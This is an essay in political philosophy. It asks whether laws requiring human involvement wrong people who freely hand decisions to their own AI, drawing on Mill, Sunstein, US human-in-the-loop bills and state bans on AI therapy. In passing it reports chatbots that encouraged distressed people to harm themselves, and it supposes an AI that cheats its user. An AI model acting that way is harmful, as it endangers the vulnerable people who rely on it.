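# The liberty objection to prohibiting voluntary delegation to AI

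## Handing decisions to one's own AI, and what a ban would forbid

AI systems can now make and carry out many decisions on a person's behalf, from selling shares to hiring staff. Some people propose a human-involvement mandate, a law requiring that a human make, approve or be able to overrule some of these decisions, even when the person concerned would rather hand them over. The liberty objection is an argument in political philosophy that such a mandate wrongs people who would freely leave those decisions to their own AI.

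Delegation to one's own AI means letting an AI system that acts for you make and carry out decisions that were yours to make, without your approving each one. Someone who asks a chatbot which pension fund to choose and follows the answer has taken advice. The choice was still hers, even if she gave it little thought. A standing order that pays the rent on the first of the month isn't delegation either, because the tenant settled everything when he set it up and left it no discretion. When a bank's AI turns down a loan application, the bank has delegated the decision, but the applicant has not. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation addresses the applicant's position, that of a person subject to a decision by somebody else's AI.

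Delegation is hardest to distinguish from taking advice. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) draw the line differently, saying that a person delegates whenever she adopts an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or less thought than she would otherwise have given the decision. The lazy pension saver has delegated by that definition. The definition has some merit, since a person who approves whatever the machine proposes is hardly deciding. But the line between approving and not approving is more useful for deciding what the law may forbid, because a law can require a signature but cannot easily require thought. Nobody knows how common delegation is on either definition. Most of the studies that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review measure willingness, adoption or self-reported use,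 and few observe people relying on AI when something is at stake.

### Three cases

A retiree lets an AI manage her savings. She has told it how much risk she can tolerate and how much cash she wants to keep available, and it buys and sells without asking her. She can cancel the arrangement at any time, and nobody else depends on the money.

A family haulage firm with a dozen lorries lets an AI quote prices to customers and hire drivers. The owners look at the accounts once a month. They could switch the system off, but their rivals use similar systems, and the owners doubt that the firm would last long without it.

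After long thought, a man gives his AI control of his money and of the contracts he signs, and permanently gives up the power to overrule it. He believes that the AI will judge better than he will, and that if he keeps a veto he will use it on his worst days.

The liberty objection is strongest when the AI does what its user wants, so that is assumed in each case. If the AI misunderstands or cheats its user, the state has an ordinary reason to intervene, as it does with a dishonest broker.

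### Why anyone would forbid it

One reason to ban delegation, even when the AI works and its user is happy, is its effect on people who do not delegate. Suppose two haulage firms bid for the same loads. At one, a manager spends an hour pricing each load. At the other, an AI does it in seconds, day or night. If customers accept the first reasonable quote, the manager's firm loses most of its work, though she may price loads just as well as the AI. This loss is the competitive penalty, which is what a person or firm loses by keeping decisions human while rivals delegate. Once enough firms have delegated, a manager can keep pricing loads herself only if she accepts that her firm will shrink.

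A rule that binds every firm would remove the penalty. If a human has to price every load, both firms take an hour and neither gains from the other's slowness. The rule has to cover every rival, since one competitor that is exempt or across a border would bring the penalty back. It also removes only the loss that comes from one firm being slower than the other. Customers still wait an hour for a quote that could have taken seconds, and somebody still pays for the manager's time. Supporters of a mandate think these losses are worth accepting. Some want to protect people who would like to keep deciding. Others fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their institutions bit by bit as those institutions stop depending on them.

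The penalty is much larger in some parts of life than in others. A neighbour who picks her own funds does not go out of business when the retiree's AI picks better ones. She may end up poorer than the retiree, and traders with faster systems may take a little from her on each trade, but she still has her savings and can still manage them. So the competitive argument is weak where a mandate looks most intrusive. Extending the mandate to the retiree requires another argument, or evidence that managing one's own savings is more competitive than it seems.

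### Paternalism, harm and contract

Opponents of mandates draw on three older ideas. One is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice against their will and for their own good. Whether a mandate is paternalistic depends on why legislators pass it, so its text alone is not enough to tell. A law that makes the retiree approve every trade is paternalistic if its purpose is to keep her from growing careless with her money. The same law is not paternalistic towards her if legislators pass it only to spare her neighbour a competitive disadvantage.

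The English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended the harm principle in 1859. Under this principle, society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, which rules out paternalism towards adults. Its other limits on coercion depend on what counts as harm. A manager who loses customers to a faster rival is worse off, but if that were enough to justify coercion, society could ban any new shop that took customers from an existing one.

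Freedom of contract is the liberty to make binding agreements on terms the parties choose. It applies most directly to the haulage firm, whose AI mainly makes agreements with customers about prices and with drivers about jobs. A law can restrict this freedom without being paternalistic, for example when it limits agreements between two willing parties because of their effect on a third.

### Human-involvement laws in the United States

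American legislators have already written many state and federal bills that mandate a "human in the loop". *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Mishal Khan, 2026) surveys these bills and sorts them into four types by how much they require of the human.

Simple human review is the least demanding requirement. Khan's example is Virginia's HB 1642, which took effect on 1 July 2025, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025). It covers decisions about criminal defendants and offenders, from pre-trial detention through sentencing to parole. Under the Code of Virginia (2025), officials may not make these decisions "without the involvement of a human decision-maker", and any use of an AI tool's recommendation is subject to any challenge the law already permits. The provision doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough.

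Worker-in-command bills give the people who work alongside a system the authority to reject or change its output. One such bill, the Right to Override Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2997* (2025), would protect health professionals who override an AI's output. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the only action listed in LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) is its referral to a Senate committee that day. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill, AB 2575, on 30 September 2026. It dealt with protection for clinicians who override such systems and responsibility when they do not. He signed another, AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the result is that professional judgment stays with the clinician, but the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law.

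An example of Khan's third type, which adds weight to human evaluation, is now law. Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on the same day as those vetoes, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision, and may not use the system's output if the human cannot do so or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Khan, writing in August while the bill was pending, described a broader measure that also covered hiring and promotion and required the reviewer to compile independent evidence. The final law omits hiring and promotion, and it lets the reviewer corroborate the decision from the same data that the system used. Each violation carries a civil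 penalty of $500.

The politics of SB 947 had little to do with the liberty objection. Unions sponsored the bill as part of a wave of labour legislation. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they won seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for. The business group CalChamber led the opposition. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes the complaint that broad definitions and undefined standards would make compliance difficult, which does not mention an employer's right to run a firm by machine.

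Laws of the last type reserve whole functions for humans. Khan cites Texas's SB 815, a 2025 law that prohibits using algorithms in denying healthcare benefits, and SB 3702, a 2026 Illinois nursing bill that lists tasks AI may not perform, such as assessments, care plans and discharge decisions. A similar California law, signed by Newsom on 30 September, forbids lawyers to leave the central parts of their job, including writing briefs and exercising legal judgment, entirely to an AI system, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

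Each of these measures restricts one party's delegation to protect someone else. Virginia restricts judges and prosecutors to protect defendants, the Texas law restricts insurers to protect patients, and the lawyers' rule restricts lawyers to protect clients. SB 947 restricts employers to protect employees, and a union may waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. The Right to Override Act would restrict hospitals that try to stop clinicians from departing from the machine's output, but clinicians could still choose to follow it.

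A defender of the liberty objection can accept most of the laws Khan describes, because the harm principle permits coercion to protect others, and a defendant awaiting sentence did not choose the judge's software. None of these laws would apply to the retiree, or to the man who gives up his veto over his own affairs. The haulage firm would be partly covered if it were in California. SB 947 would let its AI set prices and hire drivers with no human involved, and would require a human only when the firm wanted to discipline or dismiss a driver on the AI's output. Khan's survey does not prove that no American law restricts people in their own affairs, because she tracks legislation on technology and work and would probably have missed a rule about private savings. But the measures she names are a poor precedent for such a restriction. Their aims, as she describes them, are public trust, protection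 from machine error, the "human element" and workers' jobs. A ban meant to relieve people of a competitive penalty for making their own decisions has a different aim and would need its own defence.

Khan's main worry is that these laws may be too weak. A cursory review can satisfy some of them, and she quotes researchers who dismiss the human in the loop as "procedural theater". Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno make a similar point: a reviewer without the time, information or incentive to contest an output becomes a rubber stamp. This creates an awkward trade-off for supporters of a mandate. If the retiree has only to press a button marked "approve" once a day, she loses almost no liberty, and hardly anybody gains anything. A mandate strong enough to make her decide would take up her mornings. A draft of another California bill, GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), shows what strength involves. It dealt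 with AI in electricity and gas networks, and it required reviewers with relevant expertise, enough time and data to evaluate the output, authority to reject it without suffering for it, and no performance targets that made rejection impractical. A utility can hire such people. A retiree would have to become one. (The bill's author had it moved to the inactive file in May 2026.)

### The objection in four premises

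The liberty objection runs as follows.

1. People may run their own affairs.
2. Delegating decisions to one's own AI is a way of running one's own affairs.
3. A human-involvement mandate overrides the choice to delegate.
4. Neither harm to others nor any other strong reason justifies overriding that choice.
5. So the mandate is wrong.

The conclusion follows if one also grants that it is wrong to override people's choices about their own affairs without a strong reason, which few people deny. Premise 1 is almost as hard to deny in the retiree's case. It is less secure for a firm, which is not a person and whose owners' "own affairs" include other people's wages. Premise 3 depends on the mandate, because "ban" can refer to rules that forbid very different things. A rule that the retiree must make or approve each trade would end her arrangement. If the rule required only that she remain able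 to overrule the AI, it would change nothing for her, because she already can, but it would forbid what the man has done.

Most of the dispute is about premises 2 and 4. One reply to premise 2 is that a person who hands over enough decisions has stopped running her affairs. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno give this reply some support by arguing that reliance on doctors or lawyers is partial, open to challenge and backed by professional responsibility, whereas reliance on a language model may be total, opaque and without recourse. They add that almost nobody has systematically studied how repeated delegation affects a person's capacity to deliberate, so for now the reply is a hypothesis. The reply also applies to some of the three cases better than others. The retiree sets the aims and can take the job back, roughly as wealthy people have always done with their brokers. The owners of the haulage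 firm can formally take it back, but perhaps not in practice. The man cannot, and it is unclear whether he is still running his affairs or has made one last decision about them.

Premise 4, that no good reason exists, is harder to defend because a single good reason would defeat it. The competitive penalty is one candidate, and the interests of drivers who apply to the haulage firm are another. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a third, which does not depend on any AI misbehaving. If many people rely on the same system, or on systems that behave alike, their decisions become correlated. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture", in which a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even though it makes each user's decisions more accurate. If the AIs of a million retirees all sold on the same morning, each retiree might have got what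 they asked for, and together they might have lowered the value of everyone else's pension. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not think this is inevitable, because it depends on how few companies supply the models, how similar the outputs are and how far each system adapts to its user. They also point out that AI advice can bring expertise to people who could never have paid for it, and a mandate would take some of that away.

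## Whether a ban treats adults as unable to run their own lives

Opponents of paternalism object that a law requiring the retiree, for her own good, to approve every trade treats a competent adult as unable to run her own life. If they are right, her own good cannot justify the law, and its supporters need a reason that concerns other people. Mill's *On Liberty* is the usual starting point for this view, but Mill had two grounds for leaving adults alone, and they can conflict when an adult wants to stop deciding.

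### Mill's two grounds

One ground is Mill's view that an ordinary person knows far more about her own circumstances than any official can, and cares more about how her life goes. Officials have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false, and may not fit her even if they are true. In *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) applies this to Jones, who expects to choose his retirement plan badly and would like a specialist to choose it. If Jones is the best judge of his own interests, then his judgement that he should not pick the plan deserves respect too. The retiree is in the same position, with an AI in place of the specialist.

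A person can be the best judge of his own interests and still be a poor judge of pensions. To delegate the choice sensibly, he only has to know that he is bad at it and that someone else is better, which is much easier than knowing which fund will do well. But Mill's argument rests on what people know about themselves, so it doesn't show that they can judge the delegate. A woman can know exactly how much risk she can stand while knowing nothing about software. Mill's argument therefore favours letting people delegate, provided that they can find out what they are delegating to.

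Mill's other ground is that people develop judgement and moral preference only by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them, and that someone who just follows custom gets no practice. On this view, choosing is part of a good life even when somebody else would have chosen better. This can count against delegation, because after ten years of leaving everything to the AI, the retiree may have more money but worse judgement.

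Even if she has a reason not to delegate, the harm principle rules out coercing her for her own good. Coercion might also fail to exercise her judgement, if all she did was press "approve". If she stops reading fund reports, she may spend the time working out how to help her daughter through a divorce, which probably takes more judgement than choosing between two bond funds. Legislators cannot know what she will do with that time, so the knowledge ground is relevant even to a law meant to build character.

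### Deciding not to decide

Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, turns Jones's case into a general argument. People who dislike paternalism often praise active choosing, in which an institution asks people what they want instead of deciding for them. Sunstein points out that some people have chosen not to decide. They may be too busy or distrust their own judgement, and some will pay a good deal for someone else to decide. An institution that makes them choose anyway, for their own good, overrides that choice. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism.

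The argument applies only if the person made a choice that the ban would override. Sunstein distinguishes people who choose not to choose from people who merely fail to choose, for example because they procrastinate. The retiree belongs to the first group because she set her aims and appointed an AI to pursue them. A man whose bank switched on an AI manager in an app update made no such choice. Sunstein would extend the argument to people who would say, if asked, that they preferred not to decide, but that requires someone to guess their answer.

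Even if forcing people to choose for themselves is paternalistic, it may not be wrong, and Sunstein thinks it is sometimes right. His test compares the burden of making a decision with the harm of getting it wrong. The working version of *Choosing Not to Choose* also counts the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences, which may favour choosing for oneself.

To apply the test to the retiree, suppose she has $300,000 in savings. Managing it herself would take 100 hours a year, and she would pay $20 to avoid each hour, so the time costs her $2,000. Her mistakes, mostly selling after prices have fallen, cost her another $3,000, or 1% of her savings, for a total of $5,000 a year. With the AI, she spends five hours reviewing her aims, which costs her $100, pays a $600 fee and loses $900 to the AI's mistakes, for a total of $1,600. Delegating therefore saves her $3,400 a year,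 and she should manage the money herself only if what she would learn is worth more than that to her.

The answer is different if she enjoys the work enough to pay $20 an hour to do it. The 100 hours are then worth $2,000 to her, which reduces the cost of managing her own money to $1,000. Delegating would cost her $1,400, even if she enjoyed the five hours of review just as much, so she should keep managing it herself. Her age also matters. At 30, she might sensibly accept some expensive mistakes in order to learn to invest, but at 75 she would have few years left to profit from what she learned.

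A mandate could also require the first retiree, who dislikes the work, to approve each of 200 trades a year. If she spends half an hour on each, she loses another $2,000 worth of her time and may veto some good trades. At ten seconds each, the approvals take about half an hour a year, and she learns nothing from them.

She can make this calculation much more easily than a legislature can, because it depends on how she values her time and what she wants to learn. She may still get it wrong. Sunstein grants that a person may give up choosing because one recent decision went badly, or because the effort is immediate and the benefits of learning are years away. People who reject paternalism usually answer that such mistakes call for better information and do not justify the state blocking the choice. Sunstein adds that most people are overconfident, so those who decide not to choose for themselves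 may be right unusually often. He also cites research in which people underestimated how much time choosing would take. Those findings suggest that people delegate too few decisions, though they do not show that people pick the right ones to delegate.

The test also leaves out an argument that many opponents of mandates care about more, which is that adults are entitled to make their own choices, even bad ones, because overruling them insults their dignity. On this view, the figures are irrelevant, and the state would be wrong to stop the retiree for her own sake even if she lost $3,400 a year by delegating.

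### AI that steers the chooser

Sunstein supports the retiree's case less firmly than this suggests. In *Brave New World?* (2025) he discusses "choice engines", systems that recommend options based on a person's circumstances and preferences, and which the law might authorise or even require. The 2024 draft describes several that an employer might use for retirement plans. One presents a menu. Another makes people click through warnings before they can pick a plan with high fees. The most paternalistic forbids every plan except the one it rates best for the employee. Sunstein wants to keep a high degree of freedom, mainly because people differ, but he writes that the presumption in favour of free choice "is only a presumption". Good evidence that people are badly neglecting their future selves could overcome it. A government that accepted his argument might therefore let the retiree keep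 her AI but dictate what it recommends.

In the same draft, Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. A label can therefore improve the average diet while doing little for those it was meant to help. A rule that the retiree must approve each trade could fail in the same way. Conscientious people, including many who had delegated sensibly, would read every proposal, while careless people would approve trades without reading them.

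The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists who want AI to serve human flourishing, attacks Sunstein from the other side. Its *Brave New Nudge* replies to a later paper, *Liberal AI* (2026), in which Sunstein again defends choice engines, this time by appeal to the liberalism of Mill and Friedrich Hayek. The institute complains that Sunstein uses only Mill's argument that people should be free because they know best what is good for them, which weakens if an AI knows better. Mill also argued that choosing develops people, which is a reason for freedom even if the AI's recommendation is perfect. A woman who accepts the engine's choice of car may get a better car, but she gets no practice in weighing price against safety. After a decade of this, the institute argues, she can still reject the engine's advice but no longer has the judgement to do it well.

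It also raises a second concern, about who sets the standard. A choice engine has to treat some of a person's wishes as real preferences and others as biases to correct, and over time her wishes may come to match its model of her. This objection is stronger against an engine that corrects people than against an AI that pursues aims its user has set. The retiree decided how much risk to take, though her aims could still drift if she began asking the AI what they should be.

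The evidence for the loss of judgement is thin. The institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which access to ChatGPT raised high-school students' marks on practice work by 48%, but their exam marks were 17% lower once they had to manage without it. The lower exam scores matter for students, who were there to learn. But the retiree is not preparing for an exam, and a few months of schoolwork are a poor guide to ten years of delegation by an adult. The institute also cites two studies of people who misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a different problem from losing an ability.

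If the Cosmos Institute is nevertheless right, the retiree has a good reason to keep some decisions for herself. But a law that made her keep them to improve her character would be as paternalistic as a law can be. The institute does not propose such a law. Sunstein connects the aim of improving people's character with liberal perfectionism, the view that government may promote desirable traits because having them is good for people.

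### Compared with what?

Many mandates rest on the claim that AI makes mistakes. In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, replies that legislators look at those mistakes in isolation. An AI that is wrong in three cases out of a hundred may look dangerous, but less so if the person who would replace it is wrong in eight. Lobel wants lawmakers to compare humans and machines on accuracy and five other points, including how many people each can serve, how easily anyone can trace a failure and who is liable for it. She blames the current double standard partly on biases such as attachment to the status quo and distrust of anything artificial.

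One of Lobel's examples is a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel thinks the first veto was right because a human override could make the trucks less safe. She also points to commercial aviation, where aircraft may fly only a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She cites an official estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but that estimate doesn't measure how many crashes an automated driver would have had on the same roads.

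Her argument helps the retiree against a legislator who worries about the AI's mistakes, because in the figures above those mistakes cost the retiree $900 a year and her own would cost $3,000. The argument does not help her against someone who wants a mandate because of the competitive penalty. That person already accepts that the AI performs well, and the penalty for people who don't use one grows as its performance improves.

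Lobel only partly agrees with defenders of liberty. Like them, she objects to a California law that stops drivers from opting in to AI safety monitoring. But she also wants a duty to use AI where it outperforms people and, in some circumstances, a prohibition on human intervention. She considers it irrational for patients to accept worse care so that a human will make the decisions, and she thinks the law should help correct this, whereas a defender of liberty would let those patients choose a human doctor.

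She proposes compulsion mostly for government agencies, courts and other settings where someone else suffers from the error. She doesn't suggest taking savings away from people who invest badly, but a comparison of error rates gives no reason to stop short of that. The retiree's neighbour, who picks her own funds and does worse, would fail the comparison. The liberty objection protects the neighbour's decision to pick her own funds as much as the retiree's decision to delegate.

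### Soft and hard paternalism

Some interference only checks that a choice is really the person's own. Mill's example was a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Anyone may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism, in his sense, permits the state to stop a person from harming himself when his choice is not substantially voluntary, perhaps because he is misinformed or under pressure, and to delay him long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides the choice of someone who knows what he is doing. Feinberg accepted the soft kind but doubted that it was really paternalism.

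A soft paternalist could support a lot of regulation. The law might require the retiree's provider to explain what the AI can do with her money, get her agreement separately from the general terms of service, and wait a week before the arrangement begins. It might also require the provider to ask her every couple of years whether she wants to continue, which would be sensible if long delegation does weaken judgement. A soft paternalist could also support what Sunstein calls simplified active choosing, which asks people whether they want to make a decision themselves or rely on a default. He admits that even this question burdens people who would rather not answer it.

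Soft paternalism can't justify requiring someone who delegates her trading to an AI to approve every trade. Once she has understood the arrangement and freely agreed to it, later trades give no new reason to doubt her agreement. A rule that she must keep the power to overrule the AI is a harder case, because someone who gives up that power will have no later chance to correct a mistake. Mill also treated permanent engagements as a special case.

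The distinction is open to abuse, because someone has to decide how much understanding is enough. If the law let people delegate only after passing an exam in portfolio theory, most retirees would fail, and a check on whether they had chosen freely would in effect ban them from delegating. A fair check requires no more understanding than the state expects of people who make comparable choices without AI, such as hiring a human broker.

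### State laws against AI therapy

The American laws in the previous section mostly protect people from someone else's use of AI. Laws against AI therapy are closer to paternalism, because the person they protect may be the one who wants to use the AI. Illinois and Nevada passed such laws in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

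Laws restricting chatbots are an imperfect test of the liberty objection. A person who confides in a chatbot is using a service and may not be delegating any decision to it. Legislators also acted because they believed chatbots were harming people, whereas the objection is strongest when the AI does what its user wants.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 1 August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through an AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it generates. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.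 The prohibitions apply to providers, not to people looking for help, and the Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) has the same ban on offering therapy without a licensed professional but allows more choice. It took effect on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). An AI may hold therapeutic conversations with a patient who consents and already has a relationship with a therapist, though it may not determine the treatment. The Act exempts tools that the federal Food and Drug Administration has cleared. If a client already uses AI software on her own initiative, her therapist may discuss it with her and offer guidance.

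Both states define consent much as a soft paternalist would: it must be informed, written and revocable, and accepting broad terms of use does not count. They differ in what consent can achieve. In Illinois, it allows a therapist to use AI for support tasks when a session is recorded or transcribed. But an Illinois adult who understands every risk still cannot buy therapy from an AI, and that part of the law is hard paternalism if its purpose is to protect him. Tennessee's law is much milder and, as Becker's describes it, targets AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Even a strict follower of Mill could accept that, because it protects people from deception.

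Defenders mostly argue that the chatbots are unsafe or unqualified. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* quotes Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois bill, objecting to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". In MindSite News's *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025), the psychologist Linda Michaels said rules were needed so that people who need therapy actually get it. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), Senator Lori Urso cited cases in which chatbots had encouraged distressed people to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. Some of the testimony in that release supports only soft paternalism or the protection of minors. One social-service agency wanted clients to be properly informed, and the head of another was especially concerned about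 young people in the justice and child-welfare systems, to whom Mill's principle about adults does not apply.

Critics reply that the bans leave people with less help. The James Madison Institute, which urged Florida not to copy them, called them "misguided paternalism" and argued that they do nothing for the millions of Americans who cannot find or afford care. A writer for Reason doubted that AI therapy works but saw no clear evidence that it was dangerous enough to ban. R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions* argues that people will turn to AI for this kind of conversation whether or not professionals take part, so the law should let professionals supervise it.

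The R Street argument is the strongest objection to the Illinois law when the law is judged by its own aims. According to the Washington Examiner, Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, seems to have become unavailable to new users in the state. But an Illinois resident can still tell a general-purpose chatbot about his depression at three in the morning, so the ban may have removed a specialised product and left him with one not designed for therapy. Whether he is worse off depends on how the two compare with each other, and with having no one to talk to. The tragedies Urso cites show that chatbots can do terrible harm, but not how the typical adult fares with one.

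Illinois does not let an adult hire an unlicensed human as a therapist either, so anyone who thinks its AI ban treats adults like children has to explain why ordinary licensing does not. One possible answer is that a person can qualify for a licence by training and passing exams, whereas Illinois provides no way for an AI to qualify, however good it becomes. Rhode Island's law does provide a way, by exempting federally cleared tools, so it is easier to defend as a check on quality.

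### When the purpose is to protect others

A mandate is not paternalistic if it exists to protect other people. Sunstein argues in *Requiring Active Choosing* that if a state makes people decide whether to become organ donors, the aim is to help patients who need organs, so the rule is not paternalistic even towards people who hate being asked. The same goes for a rule that solves a collective-action problem, where each person does best by acting one way although everyone would be better off if nobody did. If legislators acted only for the sake of the retiree's neighbour, they would still owe the retiree a justification, but she could not complain that they had treated her as incompetent.

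Opponents can answer that laws often have mixed motives. Sunstein notes that one can defend compulsory voting as a solution to a collective-action problem, while some of its supporters also think voting is good for the voter. In a press release about its therapy law, quoted by Reason, Illinois promised to protect both patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. Southern Illinois Now reports that the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped develop the law. Protecting jobs isn't paternalistic, but it's a poor reason to keep a patient from a service he wants, and the concern for his safety may make that reason look stronger than it is.

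One way to judge a law that has both paternalistic and other reasons behind it is to set aside the paternalistic ones and ask whether the rest would be enough. Sunstein's discussion of fuel-economy standards in the 2024 draft shows that this can change which policy looks better. If the only goal is to reduce the harm that drivers do to others, he thinks a carbon tax is far better. The standards might be better if one also counts the money they save drivers who would otherwise give too little weight to future fuel costs. A person who refuses to count benefits that the state forces on people for their own good should therefore prefer the tax. This method also avoids having to find out why each legislator voted for a law, which is often impossible when a hundred of them had different reasons.

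A mandate for haulage firms loses little of its support under this test, since hardly anyone wants to make the owners price loads by hand to improve their characters. The case for making the retiree study 200 trades a year loses more. Without her own good, the remaining reasons are mainly the small disadvantage to a neighbour who picks funds herself and the risk that many similar AIs will sell at once. A limit on simultaneous sales would address that risk more directly. The neighbour's disadvantage is a weak reason to take 100 hours from the retiree, and a legislator who relied on it would be tempted to add that the work would be good for her.

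## Delegation that can be taken back and delegation that cannot

A retiree who delegates decisions to an AI can dismiss it later, but a man who has permanently given up the power to overrule his AI cannot. He has used his freedom in a way that leaves him with less of it. Opponents of paternalism disagree about his case, because some of them think respect for liberty is itself a reason not to let people give it up permanently.

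### The slavery contract

Mill discussed the extreme case, a contract in which a person sells himself as a slave, in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. English law treated such contracts as void, and Mill agreed. He argued that the reason to leave people's voluntary choices alone is concern for their liberty. A person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable or at least bearable. But a person who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose that justified letting him dispose of himself. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

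Part of this argument rests on the purpose of freedom. Mill thought that a principle protecting choice gives no support to a choice that ends all choosing. This is persuasive about slavery, but applied to smaller surrenders of freedom it would exclude too much, since every contract closes off some later choices. Mill saw the difficulty and wrote that the necessities of life continually require people to accept limits on their freedom. The rest of the argument is about what staying in an arrangement shows. If a servant stays when he is free to leave, that suggests the job suits him, but a slave's staying is no such evidence because he cannot leave. This point also applies to many arrangements short of slavery, because they can be more or less difficult to leave.

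Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy*, turned the point about evidence into a general rule. Trusting a person's judgement of his own interests makes sense when he judges from experience, especially present experience, but much less when he decides beforehand and cannot reverse the decision if it goes badly. Mill therefore wanted the law to be "extremely jealous" (suspicious) of permanent engagements, of which his main example was marriage. He thought courts should refuse to uphold them where a person cannot judge what he is taking on. If the law did uphold one, it should ensure that he had considered it carefully, and an impartial authority should be able to release him if he made a good enough case.

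Neither book condemns every irreversible choice. A retiree who buys a lifetime annuity with her savings usually cannot get the money back, and a couple who have a child cannot undo it. Mill wrote that people should be free to withdraw from almost any engagement, but he made an exception for contracts about money. He worried about promises to keep doing something, or keep obeying someone, whatever one later learned.

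### Nozick and Rothbard

The American philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill. In a 1974 passage quoted in David Ellerman's essay *Liberalism’s faux “inalienable rights” theory*, Nozick wrote that he believed a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. A post on the blog Bet On It gives the standard libertarian reason, that people have a right to sell what they own. According to Ellerman, Nozick reportedly had second thoughts late in life but never developed a theory to overturn his earlier view.

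Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, would let people make such an agreement but would not enforce it. In a chapter reprinted by Mises Daily as *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*, he imagines a worker who promises to obey a company's orders for the rest of his life. The worker may obey for as long as he likes. But Rothbard argues that a person cannot hand over control of his will like a pair of shoes, so the promise transfers nothing and the worker may leave. If the company paid him $1,000,000 in advance, he must return it with interest, but he owes no compensation for the benefits the company expected.

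Rothbard also let companies protect themselves with a performance bond, in which the worker agrees beforehand to pay a fixed sum if he leaves. The Bet On It post objects that this is a huge loophole, because an employer could demand a $1 billion penalty for quitting and the worker could never afford to use his right to leave.

Ellerman defends inalienable rights on different grounds. An employee who commits a crime on his boss's orders is still responsible for it, because agreeing to obey did not stop him being a responsible adult. So he still qualifies for the rights that responsible adults have, and a contract that gives them up is invalid. Ellerman thinks this argument counts against the ordinary employment contract as well as slavery, so most defenders of free markets cannot use it.

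### The man who gives up his veto

The man is in a much better position than a slave, because his AI pursues his own ends rather than someone else's. But Mill's point about evidence applies even without a master. Assuming that the AI does what its user wants does not help either, because the man wants no veto at 40 but may want one back at 60, and the AI can obey only one of these wishes.

He can answer part of Mill's argument. If he let the AI run his affairs for ten years while keeping his veto, and found that most of his vetoes had been mistakes, he would be judging from experience. The young people Mill had in mind bind themselves without really knowing what they are undertaking. But his experience would not cover the next thirty years, during which he may marry, fall ill or stop caring about the aims he gave the AI, and its provider will probably replace the underlying model many times.

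He doesn't need to give up his veto permanently to protect himself from his worst days, either. A one-month delay before each veto took effect would outlast most bad moods. Giving up the veto would protect him better than a delay only if he expects to be wrong for months at a time, and after that long it is hard to tell a bad mood from a change of mind.

If a man gives up his power to overrule an AI, the legal remedy depends on how he did it. If he signed a document instructing his bank to ignore him and obey the AI, a court can refuse to enforce it, so the bank has to follow his instructions when he turns up in person. Mill and Rothbard apply the same remedy to the slavery contract. It restricts him very little, because he can still let the AI stay in control for the rest of his life.

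Now suppose he destroyed the only password that would let him back in. No court is keeping him out, so courts couldn't help him by refusing to enforce the agreement. The law would have to require providers to keep a way for users to regain control, which would stop him from buying the product he wants. Mill's reasons support this rule too, because a man is no freer when software shuts him out of his own affairs than when a judge does. Rothbard's argument doesn't support it, because his theory is about when courts may use force to uphold an agreement, and here the law would use force against a provider and a customer who both agreed.

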